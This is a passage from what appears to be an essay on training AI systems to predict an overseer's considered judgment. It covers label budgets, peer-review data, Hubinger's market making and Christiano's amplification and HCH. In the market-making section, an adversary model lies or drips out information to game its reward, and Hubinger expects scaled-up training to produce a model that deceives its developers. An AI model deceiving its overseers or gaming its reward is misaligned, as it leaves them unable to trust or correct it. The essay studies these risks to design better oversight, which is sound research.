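Continuing to four hours takes another 230 minutes, so the best proportion is

n/N = √[(1 − r²)/r² × 10/230].

| Correlation r | Ten-minute ratings | Continued to four hours | Worth as much as this many four-hour ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 369 | 245 | 252 |
| 0.6 | 811 | 226 | 305 |
| 0.9 | 1,806 | 182 | 671 |

If reviewers spent all 1,000 hours on four-hour ratings, they would produce 250. Adding quick ratings helps very little if their correlation with the four-hour ratings is 0.3, but at 0.9 it makes the same hours more than twice as useful. Even then, reviewers should spend about 70% of their hours continuing from quick ratings to the full four hours. The correlation holds only for the kind of summary the developer sampled, and training the model will change its summaries.

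There is no equally neat formula for training a predictor, but Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured something similar. They trained a language model on cheap, unreliable labels and then on good labels that cost ten times as much. If a good label costs $1, these were the best mixtures:

| Budget | Share of labels that should be cheap | Accuracy |
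|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A developer with $257 would spend roughly half of it on good labels and half on cheap ones. With less money, the developer can't afford enough good labels to teach the model the task. With much more, cheap labels aren't worth buying. Larger models needed fewer good labels.

The quick labels in this experiment came from a small language model, and hurried people may make different kinds of mistakes. If finding an error in a summary takes three hours, ten-minute ratings won't reflect it, and collecting more of them won't help. The predictor can learn what a summary with a hidden error looks like only from the slow labels.

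The developer also has to choose which questions get slow labels. Mallen and Belrose tried choosing the ones where the partly trained model was least certain, which helped a little with a labeling budget of $257. But this method would miss summaries that look obviously good but aren't, so some of the slow labels should go to questions chosen at random.

A second opinion on the same summary may be more useful than a first opinion on a new one. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of a standard set of images and found that relabeling old examples helped more when there were more errors. For slow judgments, this suggests checking early how often two reviewers disagree after four hours.

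### When can someone foresee a revision?

If the developer already has the quick judgment, the model only needs to predict how further deliberation would change it. This is the same task as predicting the slow judgment, but it suggests a stricter test: whether the model is more accurate than simply repeating the quick judgment. If 80% of people give the same answer both times, repeating the first answer is already 80% accurate, so a useful model has to do better than 80%.

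Someone who knows more than a judge can often predict which way the judge will revise a probability, even if the judge is rational. Rational judges can't expect their own probabilities to move in a particular direction, but that limit applies only to predictions based on what the judge already knows.

Suppose Alice gives a claim a probability of 50%, and some public records would settle it. The predictor is 90% sure that the claim is true. If Alice is certain to find the records before time runs out, the predictor should expect her probability to rise by 40 points. If she has only an even chance of finding them, and would otherwise stay at 50%, the expected rise is 20 points. In general, it is

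f (k − p),

where f is the chance that she finds the records, k is the predictor's probability for the claim, and p is hers. The predictor therefore has to know how Alice searches as well as what is true.

A predictor that knows less than the judge can still foresee revisions if the judge handles evidence badly. For example, someone who knows only that a forecaster tends to overreact to news and then drift back can predict the drift. Language models can have predictable habits too. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses forecasting questions and debates about values to test whether a model's beliefs become entrenched as it reasons.

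### Peer review before and after the authors reply

Scientific conferences produce many paired judgments. Reviewers score a paper, its authors reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected more than 73,000 pairs of scores from before and after the replies at a large machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025.

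Most scores stayed the same, 81% in the first year and 75% in the second. When scores changed, they nearly always rose, with about 15 increases for every decrease across both years, so someone could predict the direction of a change without reading the paper. If the first scores had been rational estimates of what the reviewer would think later, increases and decreases would have roughly balanced out. Perhaps authors' replies usually clear up misunderstandings, reviewers start low to leave room for negotiation, or reviewers give in to pressure.

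Kargaran and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same. They measured it by F1, which is 1 for a model that finds every case of a given outcome with no false alarms. Its F1 averaged 0.51 across the three outcomes, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. It did reasonably well on increases (0.59) but poorly on decreases (0.18).

The best predictors were the reviewer's own first score and the average score from the other reviewers. A reviewer who gives a paper a 3 when everyone else gives it a 6 is likely to raise that score. The model has an advantage here because reviewers don't see the other scores until they have submitted their own. The number of messages the reviewer posted during the discussion also helped, but a developer who wants a real forecast would have to leave it out because nobody knows it when the first score comes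 in.

These revised scores are an imperfect substitute for judgments made after a specified amount of thinking time. Nobody recorded how long the reviewers thought, and before revising their scores they had heard from authors who wanted a higher score, seen what their colleagues thought and perhaps read an improved paper.

Earlier and later judgments are also easy to mix up. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, examined 3,006 reviews from a language-technology conference that keeps every version, and found that 29.7% of the overall scores changed after the authors replied. Many datasets keep only the final score, even though the reviewer may have written the text before the reply. When Lu had four models predict scores from review text, using the final score instead of the first changed which model performed best. Anyone collecting slow judgments should therefore record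 which version of the work each rating refers to.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* reports a trial in which eight people rated chatbot answers immediately and again an average of 44 hours later. Of 40 changes in how much they trusted an answer, 32 were decreases. People had often acted on the answer or checked it in the meantime, so the changes aren't purely the effect of thinking longer. The trial also produced only 71 pairs of ratings, far too few to train a predictor.

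### Christiano's scheme: deliberate 1% of the time

All these methods separate collecting labels from using the predictor, but Christiano combines the two in his essay on considered judgment, preserved by Arbital. The machine answers questions by predicting what he would say after a few days of thought, and 1% of the time he spends those days thinking about the question himself.

The machine keeps a log of past questions, each followed by Christiano's real answer. Given a new question, it predicts what would come next in the log. In the first version of the scheme, 1% of the time it also generates a random question, Christiano spends a few days answering it, and the question and answer go into the log. He can consult the machine as often as he likes while he deliberates. Those consultations don't trigger further deliberations, so the work doesn't multiply.

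If the predictions are perfect, the machine's answers match what he would say with the machine's help, which makes them his considered judgment.

A random string of letters almost never forms a meaningful question, so a machine could answer 99.999% of random questions correctly and get every meaningful one wrong. As with QACI's random file, Christiano might also get suspicious if a random question made sense, and not answer it as he normally would.

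His fix is to train the machine on the kinds of question it really receives. The log now contains two kinds of entry, one for answers and one for questions, with a marker to show which comes next. In the 1% of cases:

1. The machine predicts what a typical question would be, and Christiano deliberates on that one.
2. The machine picks a question at random from those it has just had to answer, including any that Christiano asked while deliberating.
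3. With probability one half, his question and answer go into the log. Otherwise, the question from step 2 goes in, without an answer.

The machine learns from the second kind of entry what real questions look like, so the questions it makes up for Christiano come to resemble them. If it predicts well, it trains on the same mixture of questions that it has to answer.

A million questions would still lead to about 10,000 deliberations, which would take one person about 80 years at two days each. Christiano says similar tricks can reduce the work further, but that would leave even fewer real answers to learn from.

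Rare questions are a harder problem. Only half of the 10,000 deliberations add an answer to the log. If one question in 100,000 is about whether to shut down a power station, the expected number of logged answers to such questions is 0.05. The machine would probably have to answer one without having seen a real example, and its mistakes on such questions would barely change its average accuracy. A developer could deliberately add more of them, but the logged questions would then no longer match the real mixture.

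The essay assumes a very powerful prediction algorithm. With a weaker one, it would make sense to request real deliberations both at random and whenever the predictor's confidence is low. Ought similarly wanted predictors to be well calibrated so that a system could refer unfamiliar cases to a person for guidance.

### Can current language models predict a change of mind?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave language models almost exactly the task of predicting a revision. They had 1,035 people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for five to ten turns, and rate it again. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as selling something. The models' predictions of how far each person would move correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models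 consistently predicted too much movement and others too little.

Predicting a person's later judgment depends heavily on knowing their first one. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, and had six models predict each person's final answer. Given the person's first answer, the models were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. When they had to guess the first answer from demographics and personality, they failed. They also predicted too many small changes, while people usually kept their answer but sometimes changed it a lot.

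This gives developers a reason to collect the overseer's quick judgment even when it seems to predict the slow one poorly. They also have reason to compare any model with one that repeats the first answer, since most people kept theirs.

Role-play has worked no better in other studies. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models role-played the author of a post and judged whether a reply would change the author's view. Their answers agreed only slightly with what real people had said. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that the models' initial beliefs differed from people's in 10 of 12 comparisons.

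Simulating a whole panel is even harder. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean poll in which citizens studied and debated whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants with an opinion, support for finishing them rose from 57.0% to 59.2%. The simulated participants, built from real survey records, ended with a majority against in all six models tested. The simulated participants changed their minds about as much when they couldn't see each other's arguments, so a lively simulated debate is not evidence that a real one would go the same way.

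These studies all used general-purpose models and brief interventions or members of the public, so they provide little evidence about a model trained on hundreds of experts' four-hour ratings. They do show that a developer can't replace those ratings with a chatbot's guesses.

### Predicting a field's verdict

Models do better at predicting how a research community will eventually judge a piece of work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on signals of how the community received papers, which raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trained models on publication records, and training helped in all 24 combinations of model and field.

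Here the target combines the decisions of many people over a long time, and it may not match any single reviewer's view. In the second study, 48 management experts agreed with each other barely more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.047 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model could therefore predict the field's verdict accurately but be a poor guide to what one overseer would conclude after a month. Its predictions could still be useful evidence, much as the truth was in the 2018 experiment.

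### Reward models that think for longer

Many recent reward models reason before they give a score. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) both aim to improve scores by using more computation. *CAMEL* (2026) looks even more like slow judgment, because its model first picks the better of two answers, then reflects and gives a final verdict if its confidence is below a threshold. *ReflectRM* (2026) also trains a model to assess its own analyses.

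In these systems the model thinks for longer, but the target stays the same. CAMEL rewards the final verdict for matching a fixed label. If that label came from someone who spent 30 seconds on it, the model learns to use its extra thinking to predict what a person would say after 30 seconds. The change from its first verdict to its final one isn't a prediction of how the person's verdict would change with more deliberation.

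The extra computation doesn't always help, either. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually improved judgments of legal answers. But in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), giving Gemini 3.1 Pro about four times as much reasoning raised the cost of 200 gradings from about $7 to $29 and left its agreement on which proofs should pass at 84%. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, improved from 72% to 84%. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) also reports that larger models gain less, because they already judge well without reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no evidence that reasoning models were less prone to human-like biases than comparable non-reasoning models.

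A developer can combine the two approaches by training a reasoning reward model on four-hour labels. The overseer's hours and the model's computation are then separate budgets. More computation may help the model better predict what the overseer would say after four hours. To learn what the overseer would say after 40 hours, the model needs some labels from people who spent that long, or another way of approximating those labels.

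## Predicting an overseer's final view while an adversary supplies arguments

A predictor trained on four-hour ratings learns what reviewers conclude from what they notice in four hours. If no reviewer thought to run a paper's code, the ratings can't reflect what running it would have shown. *AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposes addressing this by training a second model to look for arguments that would change the overseer's mind.

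### The procedure

Take a yes-or-no question. A predictor, an adversary and a human go through these steps:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes an argument that should move the human as far as possible from that estimate, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
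4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimates stop changing, or until a limit on the number of rounds.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

If pₜ is the predictor's estimate after t arguments, its loss for that estimate is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ),

which is lowest when pₜ = p*. The human gives no opinion until the end, so the predictor's next estimate stands in for the human's reaction to each argument. The adversary's reward is the size of the change,

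|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

Suppose the question is whether a reviewer will consider a research summary reliable. The adversary first points out that the researchers tested their model on some of its training data, then argues that this affects only one of the paper's five tests, and finally that the summary's main figure averages all five. After reading all three arguments, the reviewer settles on a 60% chance that the summary is reliable.

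| | Prediction | Predictor's loss | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 80% | 0.78 | |
| After the first | 30% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| After the second | 65% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| After the third | 60% | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Training penalizes the predictor's first estimate, which it makes before seeing any arguments, for missing the reviewer's final view. Over many questions, the predictor should therefore learn to anticipate the arguments and make first estimates close to that final view. The developer can then discard the adversary and use the predictor alone.

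For open-ended questions, the predictor gives a probability distribution over the answers the human might write. The adversary's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

### What a stable prediction is meant to show

The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a claim is true, and a trader can raise the claim's probability to 80%. The trader can double their money on average by buying shares and then raising the probability. If traders can influence the probability in this way but the price stays at 40 cents, probably nothing they could still do would change the probability much.

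In Hubinger's version, the claim is that the human will say yes, and the traders use arguments to exert influence. If some argument could move the prediction from 60% to 20%, the adversary would earn 0.40 by using it. When the best argument it can find would earn only 0.05, no single remaining argument should change the prediction much.

This reasoning requires an adversary that can find the best argument and a predictor that knows how the human would react. If the predictor wrongly assumes that reviewers ignore problems with training data, it won't change its estimate when a reviewer would change their mind. Two facts that matter only together could also be missed, unless the adversary puts both in one message.

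The adversary must also be myopic, meaning it optimizes only for the next change in the prediction. Otherwise it might release information in tiny pieces to earn more over time. For this reason, Christiano had rejected Katja Grace's similar idea of paying a liar for information that changes your mind. Hubinger sees the requirement as an advantage, because he expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans across several steps at all than how far ahead it plans.

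A myopic adversary can still lie. Hubinger proposes letting the adversary question the earlier version of itself that wrote an argument and inspect that version's internals. If a lie moves the prediction from 80% to 30%, exposing it moves the prediction back and earns the adversary another 0.50. The predictor should eventually learn that lies get exposed and stop reacting to them, at which point lying earns the adversary nothing.

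### A bad argument that survives every reply

Hubinger doubts that this is enough. Some false argument might remain more convincing to the human than any correct one, even after the human has heard every counterargument. The prediction would then be stable and match the human's final view, but that view would be wrong. He tentatively thinks market making probably handles this better than debate, because the adversary can argue for any position, not just the two the debaters chose.

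One commenter described an extreme case in which the first argument persuades the human to give an extreme answer and read nothing else. Later arguments can't change the human's mind, so the prediction stops changing after the first one. That argument resembles the virus in Christiano's account of considered judgment, which is a text that makes its readers repeat it.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, found that AI judges kept changing their verdicts over ten rounds of adaptive argument, mostly away from the correct answer. This gives some reason for concern, though people may respond differently.

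The prediction might also never settle. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, gave an example in which a human has to estimate how many of 100 coins landed heads. Both models can see every coin, but each argument reveals only one to the human, who counts each hidden coin as half a head. The human's estimate starts at 50, and each revealed coin moves it up or down by 0.5.

If the predictor knew which coins the adversary would reveal, it could give the human's final estimate immediately, and the adversary would earn nothing. An adversary that picks coins at random does better, because the predictor has to keep revising its prediction. Hubinger replied that an adversary that randomizes to stay unpredictable is considering how its habits shape the predictor's training, which he doesn't count as myopic. Shah expected ordinary training to fail at this point. Hubinger agreed that it would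 need some further constraint, and said nobody knew whether the ones he had suggested would work.

### Dai's question: the settled view, or the view at round 20?

Wei Dai asked Hubinger what the predictor would do with a question that takes people much longer to settle than any in its training data. He compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it in the centuries since and are still confused, partly because they don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading under free speech.

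Dai then suggested that the answer depends on when the procedure stops during training. If it always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to give the human's view at that round. On a question still far from settled, that view could be almost random, because it would depend on the person's background and psychology. This would be less of a problem if people stayed uncertain until they had heard enough, but Dai thought most people would find that hard. The alternative is to continue until the view converges and throw out questions that take too long. This leaves open whether the predictor could work out the settled view on slower questions.

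Hubinger had the second rule in mind, but said he couldn't really answer because it depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows. The best available method was to ask what the simplest model that fits the training data would do. He thought this usually pointed to a model that deceives its developers, or at least one they didn't intend. Checking the model's internal workings during training might prevent that. He offered market making mainly as a good training target, and didn't claim to have solved how to get a model to adopt it.

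Dai made the problem more precise by comparing two models that predict hₙ(q), the human's view of question q after n arguments. The intended model predicts the view at convergence. The other predicts h_N(q), where N is a fixed round after the view on every training question has converged. Both models give the same answers in training and so have the same loss, which means the training data doesn't favor the intended one. They differ only on questions that take more than N rounds to converge.

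For example, let N be 20, and suppose the human's view is 70% until a decisive argument arrives and 20% from then on.

| What the model predicts | Decisive argument at round 12 | At round 200 | At round 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View at convergence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| View at round 20 | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Average view over a random number of rounds | 21% | 29% | 70% |

Dai asked whether a model that had learned to predict the view at round 20 would be an inner alignment failure (the model pursues something other than its training objective), an outer one (the objective itself is wrong), or neither. Hubinger called it an inner failure but agreed that the distinction was murky.

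Dai was thinking of people asking their AI adviser about urgent decisions with large consequences, such as whether to support a proposed system of government based on AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that is trying to extort most of their resources. Their views on such questions might take orders of magnitude longer to converge than on any question in training.

Hubinger gave three guesses, each assuming that training goes better than the last. If developers simply scaled up current methods, he expected the model to try to trick them. If it wasn't deceptive, it would probably be pursuing some odd proxy for the human's view. If it was reporting the human's view after some number of rounds, he doubted that it would use a fixed cutoff, because that isn't the simplest method. It might instead average over a random number of rounds, with long runs exponentially less likely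 than short ones. The last row of the table shows such a model, with an average of 1,000 rounds. It does fairly well on the question that takes 200 rounds and fails on the one that takes 5,000.

Dai also asked whether Hubinger worried about people losing an enormous amount of value through bad decisions of this kind. Hubinger took the risk seriously. He thought people should ideally avoid irreversible decisions while they were still working things out, though he conceded this might not be possible. He also hoped that more capable AI systems would help people decide better, if developers could get those systems to honestly report the information they have.

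A developer could test part of this by training the predictor only on questions where the overseer's view settles within ten rounds, then checking it on questions that take 50. If it fails, it has clearly not learned to give the settled view, but even if it passes, it might still fail on a question that takes people a century to settle.

### How far can the overseer get with t arguments?

In Shah's coin example, ten arguments can move the human's estimate only as far as 45 or 55, even if all 100 coins landed heads and both models know it. Shah objected more generally that market making may not be competitive with debate. At best, the predictor reports what the human thinks after reading the t most relevant arguments. In debate, the hope is that a transcript of the same length leads to the answer the human would reach by inspecting a tree of arguments that grows exponentially with t. This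 is because a debate judge only has to recognize the better of two arguments, while the human in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone.

Shah illustrated this with adding up a list of numbers, where each argument can show the sum of only two numbers. With 1,024 numbers, one side in a debate states the sum of each half, the other picks a half that it says is wrong, and they repeat this until, after ten halvings, they reach a single number that the judge can check. In market making, the human has no reason to believe the adversary's claim about half the list, so checking the total takes 1,023 additions.

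Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own answers to other questions. The human would accept only two kinds of argument. One is that the sum of a single number is that number. The other is that the predictor gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second, so the sum of the whole list is x + y. If the predictor is wrong about a list of one number, the adversary can exploit the error, so an unexploitable predictor gets those lists right. The same holds for lists of two, of four, and so on up to 1,024. The human has to read only one argument. Hubinger thought this would extend to any question a computer program can decide.

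Shah responded that the human now has to trust answers they can't check, and that many of those answers will be wrong early in training. The predictor could also justify its errors in a circle, for example by citing 2 + 5 = 8 to support 8 − 5 = 2 and vice versa. Christiano's oracle has the same weakness with chess positions that lead to each other. In a debate, the opponent can point out the circle if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

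Another participant thought people would naturally prefer arguments that build on simpler cases, so correct answers would spread upward from the simplest ones. But the participant admitted that many questions have no obvious simpler cases. Hubinger believed the human could in theory insist on simpler cases for anything a computer can work out, while Shah doubted that a real person could. Building on simpler cases works for sums, but nobody in the discussion showed how it would work for a judgment like whether a research plan is worth pursuing.

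### Experiments with language models

In a 2024 student project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Cameron Holmes showed that open-weight models could play the two roles, but did not implement the training or evaluate whether the method works.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, November 2025) reported a larger test. It used the same model as predictor and adversary, with prompts instead of training. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a number from 0 to 1. The adversary then wrote one sentence to move that number as far as possible, "without making up information". They repeated this until the last three judgments were within 0.2 of each other, up to a maximum of ten judgments. Gho and colleagues tested 16 models and compared the accuracy of the last judgment with that of the first. The table gives the average change in percentage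 points.

| Benchmark | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied a lot around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark, while one mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on justice. The Llama average on TruthfulQA comes mostly from one model, which gained 17 points. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

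The baseline was the model's first answer, so some of the improvement may have come from answering again rather than from the adversary's arguments. The stopping rule was also loose, since it would count a prediction that rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5 as settled.

In this experiment, the predictor estimated the answer to the question, and Gho and colleagues scored it against the benchmark's labels. No person read the arguments, so there was no later human view (p*) to predict. The results suggest that adversarial prompting can improve some models' answers, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn to predict an overseer's final view.

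In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured people's views before and after they read AI arguments, in five experiments with 507 people in total. The share of individual judges who chose the correct answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not rise after a single AI model argued for one answer. A similar test of market making would record people's views after the last argument and compare them with the predictor's first estimate. Researchers could then show the same people new arguments from a different adversary to check whether their views had settled.

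## Amplification: replacing one long deliberation with many short ones

A model can learn to predict what reviewers conclude after four hours because some reviewers have spent four hours. Nobody has spent 40 years reviewing a research summary, so there are no 40-year ratings to train on. Amplification tries to approximate deliberation this long by splitting a hard question among many people, or models that imitate people, who each work for a short time.

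Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes for a task, but you can hand up to 100 smaller tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also experiences 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer immediately. Each copy can in turn use 100 copies of its own, and so on. You could clearly do more with this help than alone, but delegating takes time. If you used all 100 copies, you would have nine seconds per task to write the question and read the answer.

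### HCH, and a training loop that approximates it

Christiano's ideal version has no limit on depth. Suppose Hugh, the human overseer, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) calls this process HCH, an abbreviation of the title, and describes it as the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though one with plenty of problems.

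Richard Kennaway, a commenter, asked how the process could ever finish. It can't if Hugh passes every question on. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh answer the questions he can and split up the rest. For example, if Hugh can't prove a theorem but sees that three smaller results would let him, he asks for a proof of each. The copy working on the first one may split it again. Eventually some copy gets a piece it can prove directly, and each copy returns its proof to whoever asked for it.

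Nobody can build an infinite tree, but a developer can train a model to approximate one:

1. The overseer answers some questions alone, and a model, M₀, learns to imitate the answers.
2. The overseer answers more questions with help from M₀, and a new model, M₁, learns to imitate those answers.
3. M₁ becomes the helper, and the process repeats.

M₁ imitates a person with a helper, M₂ imitates a person whose helper is M₁, and so on, with each round adding a level to the tree.

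Christiano distinguishes this from training a model to predict what the ideal HCH would say. A good prediction of HCH would usually be the better answer, but nobody can produce HCH's answers for a model to learn from. The loop needs only labels that people can produce by working with the current model for the allotted time.

The result can't be more capable than the underlying learning algorithm, and Christiano didn't know whether it would match it. He guessed it probably wouldn't if the model imitates the overseer, but probably would if the model learns to produce answers that the assisted overseer rates highly. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because an overseer who is more cautious about using the helper's answers will benefit less from them.

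### One day each, ten questions each, ten levels

The target now has two budgets: the time each person gets, t, and the size of the tree. If everyone except those at the bottom asks b questions, and the tree has d levels, the total thinking time is

t (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1).

In the comments on Christiano's post, the reader cousin_it asked what such a tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten questions. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people, who together spend roughly 3 million years.

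The billion people at the bottom do 90% of this work, and they have nobody to ask for help. The quality of the final answer therefore depends heavily on what one person can do alone in a day and on how well the people higher up choose the questions.

In HCH, time stops for each person while the copies work. With real people or models, the tree would take about ten days if everyone could ask all ten questions at once. If each question depended on the answer to the previous one, only one person could work at a time, and the tree would take the full 3 million years.

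The training loop takes much less human time because a model stands in for everyone below the top level. With 500 one-day answers per round, ten rounds take 5,000 days, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. But any mistakes in the model's imitation become part of the help the overseer gets in the next round.

Christiano guessed that a tree of this size might be enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to information they hadn't read. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it doubted it, because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level, but Christiano didn't reply.

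Nobody in this tree would have studied physics for more than a day. For the guess to be right, the tree has to do something that none of its members understands. This is possible in principle, because a worker can carry out one step of a calculation without knowing its purpose. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out that if each worker carries out one step of a simple computer, a large enough tree can run any program. But somebody in the tree still has to come up with a program that discovers general relativity.

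### Is this the same as one person thinking for a long time?

In 2021 several researchers argued about this while discussing how to train models that know more than their trainers. They considered a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. Rohin Shah said that after a year of studying the relevant law, the owner might do as well as an expert. That much study would usually be impractical, but iterated amplification might provide something similar for training an AI.

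John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that amplification gives the owner more people without giving any one person more time. Shah agreed that he had spoken loosely. The hope was that a team of, say, 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner could write as good a contract as an owner who was already an expert. Wentworth saw no reason to expect HCH to have the same benefits as one person thinking for a long time, and asked where that idea had come from.

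Ajeya Cotra, whose proposal was under discussion, gave the example of buying a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighborhoods, and compare the neighborhoods on dozens of features, such as safety and price. She could check them all herself with enough time, or she could have many clones of herself each check a single feature of a single neighborhood. Other clones would combine these reports into a verdict on each neighborhood, then compare neighborhoods in pairs until one was left.

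With 200 cities, 24 neighborhoods in each and 24 features to check per neighborhood, there are 115,200 checks. At an hour each, they would take one person about 58 years of full-time work, while the clones would finish in an hour. Choosing among the 4,800 neighborhoods would then take 13 rounds of comparisons.

Wentworth replied that the example assumes that problems factor, meaning they split into parts people can work on separately. Cotra agreed that amplification depends on this. Checking prices is easy to split up, but deciding what matters may not be. A buyer who visited 40 neighborhoods might discover that she cares more about quiet than about price. A clone looking up crime figures for one neighborhood has little chance of discovering this, and the clones who compare neighborhoods start with her original priorities.

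Christiano said that HCH would be like a person thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether all would go well. He said the meaning of "a human thinking 10,000 years" is unclear, since no one can live that long, and that HCH is one way to define it. People tend to assume that a person who thought for that long would keep their values, and he warned that HCH wouldn't automatically preserve them.

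Shah thought the comparison between a large team of non-experts and one person thinking for a long time didn't have to be literally true. In his view, amplification needs the team to be as capable as an expert, and the comparison just makes this seem more plausible. Wentworth found the claim about capability more sensible, and said that describing the team's work as long thought suggests a structural similarity that doesn't exist. Shah agreed.

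The tree's answer is therefore a different training target from h(q, u, T), the overseer's judgment after time T, however large T is. To specify it, a developer has to give the time per person, the number of questions each person may ask and the number of levels in the tree.

The difference probably matters most for questions about values. As one commenter on HCH noted, long reflection on values seems to require people to change a lot, and every copy in the tree starts as the same person. That is partly an advantage, since Christiano worries that long reflection may change people's priorities. But copies with a day each can't easily settle a question like whether to move to another country.

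### What can go wrong on the way up

Wentworth expects HCH to fail in much the same way as real bureaucracies. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores their question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a gripping argument. A reader who finds it persuasive passes it on. Messages that readers tend to pass on reach the top whether or not they are true, even if everyone means well.

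In the ten-level tree, if one in a million of the people at the bottom writes such a message, there are 1,000 of them. Each has to get past eight people to reach the person at the top. If each reader passes it on half the time, about four arrive. If each reader passes it on a tenth of the time, the chance that any arrives is about 1 in 100,000. So if people read moderately more carefully, far fewer messages get through, as long as a message doesn't fool all the readers in the same way, which it might, since copies of one person may well share a weakness.

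Wei Dai thought Wentworth was relying too much on experience with human institutions. He argued that much of the trouble in organizations comes from people who want different things and distort information for their own benefit, whereas copies of one person mostly want the same things. An ideal tree also has unlimited labor for checking. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal. Dai remained skeptical of HCH for other reasons, but still wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited labor wouldn't be enough.

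### How little time can each person have?

Christiano's argument that a four-year-old would gain little from an oracle also applies to adults who have too little time. In the essay preserved by Arbital, he says his own judgment would be no good if he had only a few seconds per question, because he wouldn't have time to use the oracle's answers.

If he is right, more copies can't fully make up for less time. Each person needs some minimum amount of time before each level can improve on the one below. With less than that, people send up answers too poor for anyone above to use, and a larger tree only produces more of them. The minimum probably depends on the task. A person can add two numbers in seconds but may need an hour just to understand the aim of a research paper.

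A developer can look for the minimum by keeping the total time fixed and varying how it is divided. For the research summaries, 24 workers with 10 minutes each, 8 with 30 minutes and 4 with an hour all use the four hours one reviewer would have. If the 10-minute teams miss errors that the one-hour teams find, 10 minutes is probably too short for this task, at least in small teams. Comparing the teams' ratings with those of a single four-hour reviewer would show how closely the tree matches one person's slow judgment.

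Longer budgets are harder to train on, because a model can learn to imitate ten minutes of work more easily than a day's. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more broadly, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, that Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky saw no single setting of all the variables at which the whole scheme would work. Christiano himself wrote in *Capability amplification* (2019) that this problem looked less tractable than the others in his research program.

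### Keeping a worker to 15 minutes

With real workers, somebody has to decide whether the clock runs while a worker waits for an answer. If it does, the entire tree has to finish within the top person's 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose. Ought considers three alternatives:

- Pause the clock. The worker can go on thinking while waiting, so a "15-minute" answer may reflect much more thought.
- Pause the clock and change workers. One person works until the first sub-question, and someone else takes over when the answer arrives. The second person knows only what the first wrote down.
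- Have the worker write a simple program in advance for combining the answers. Nobody has to wait, but the worker can't react if an answer is surprising.

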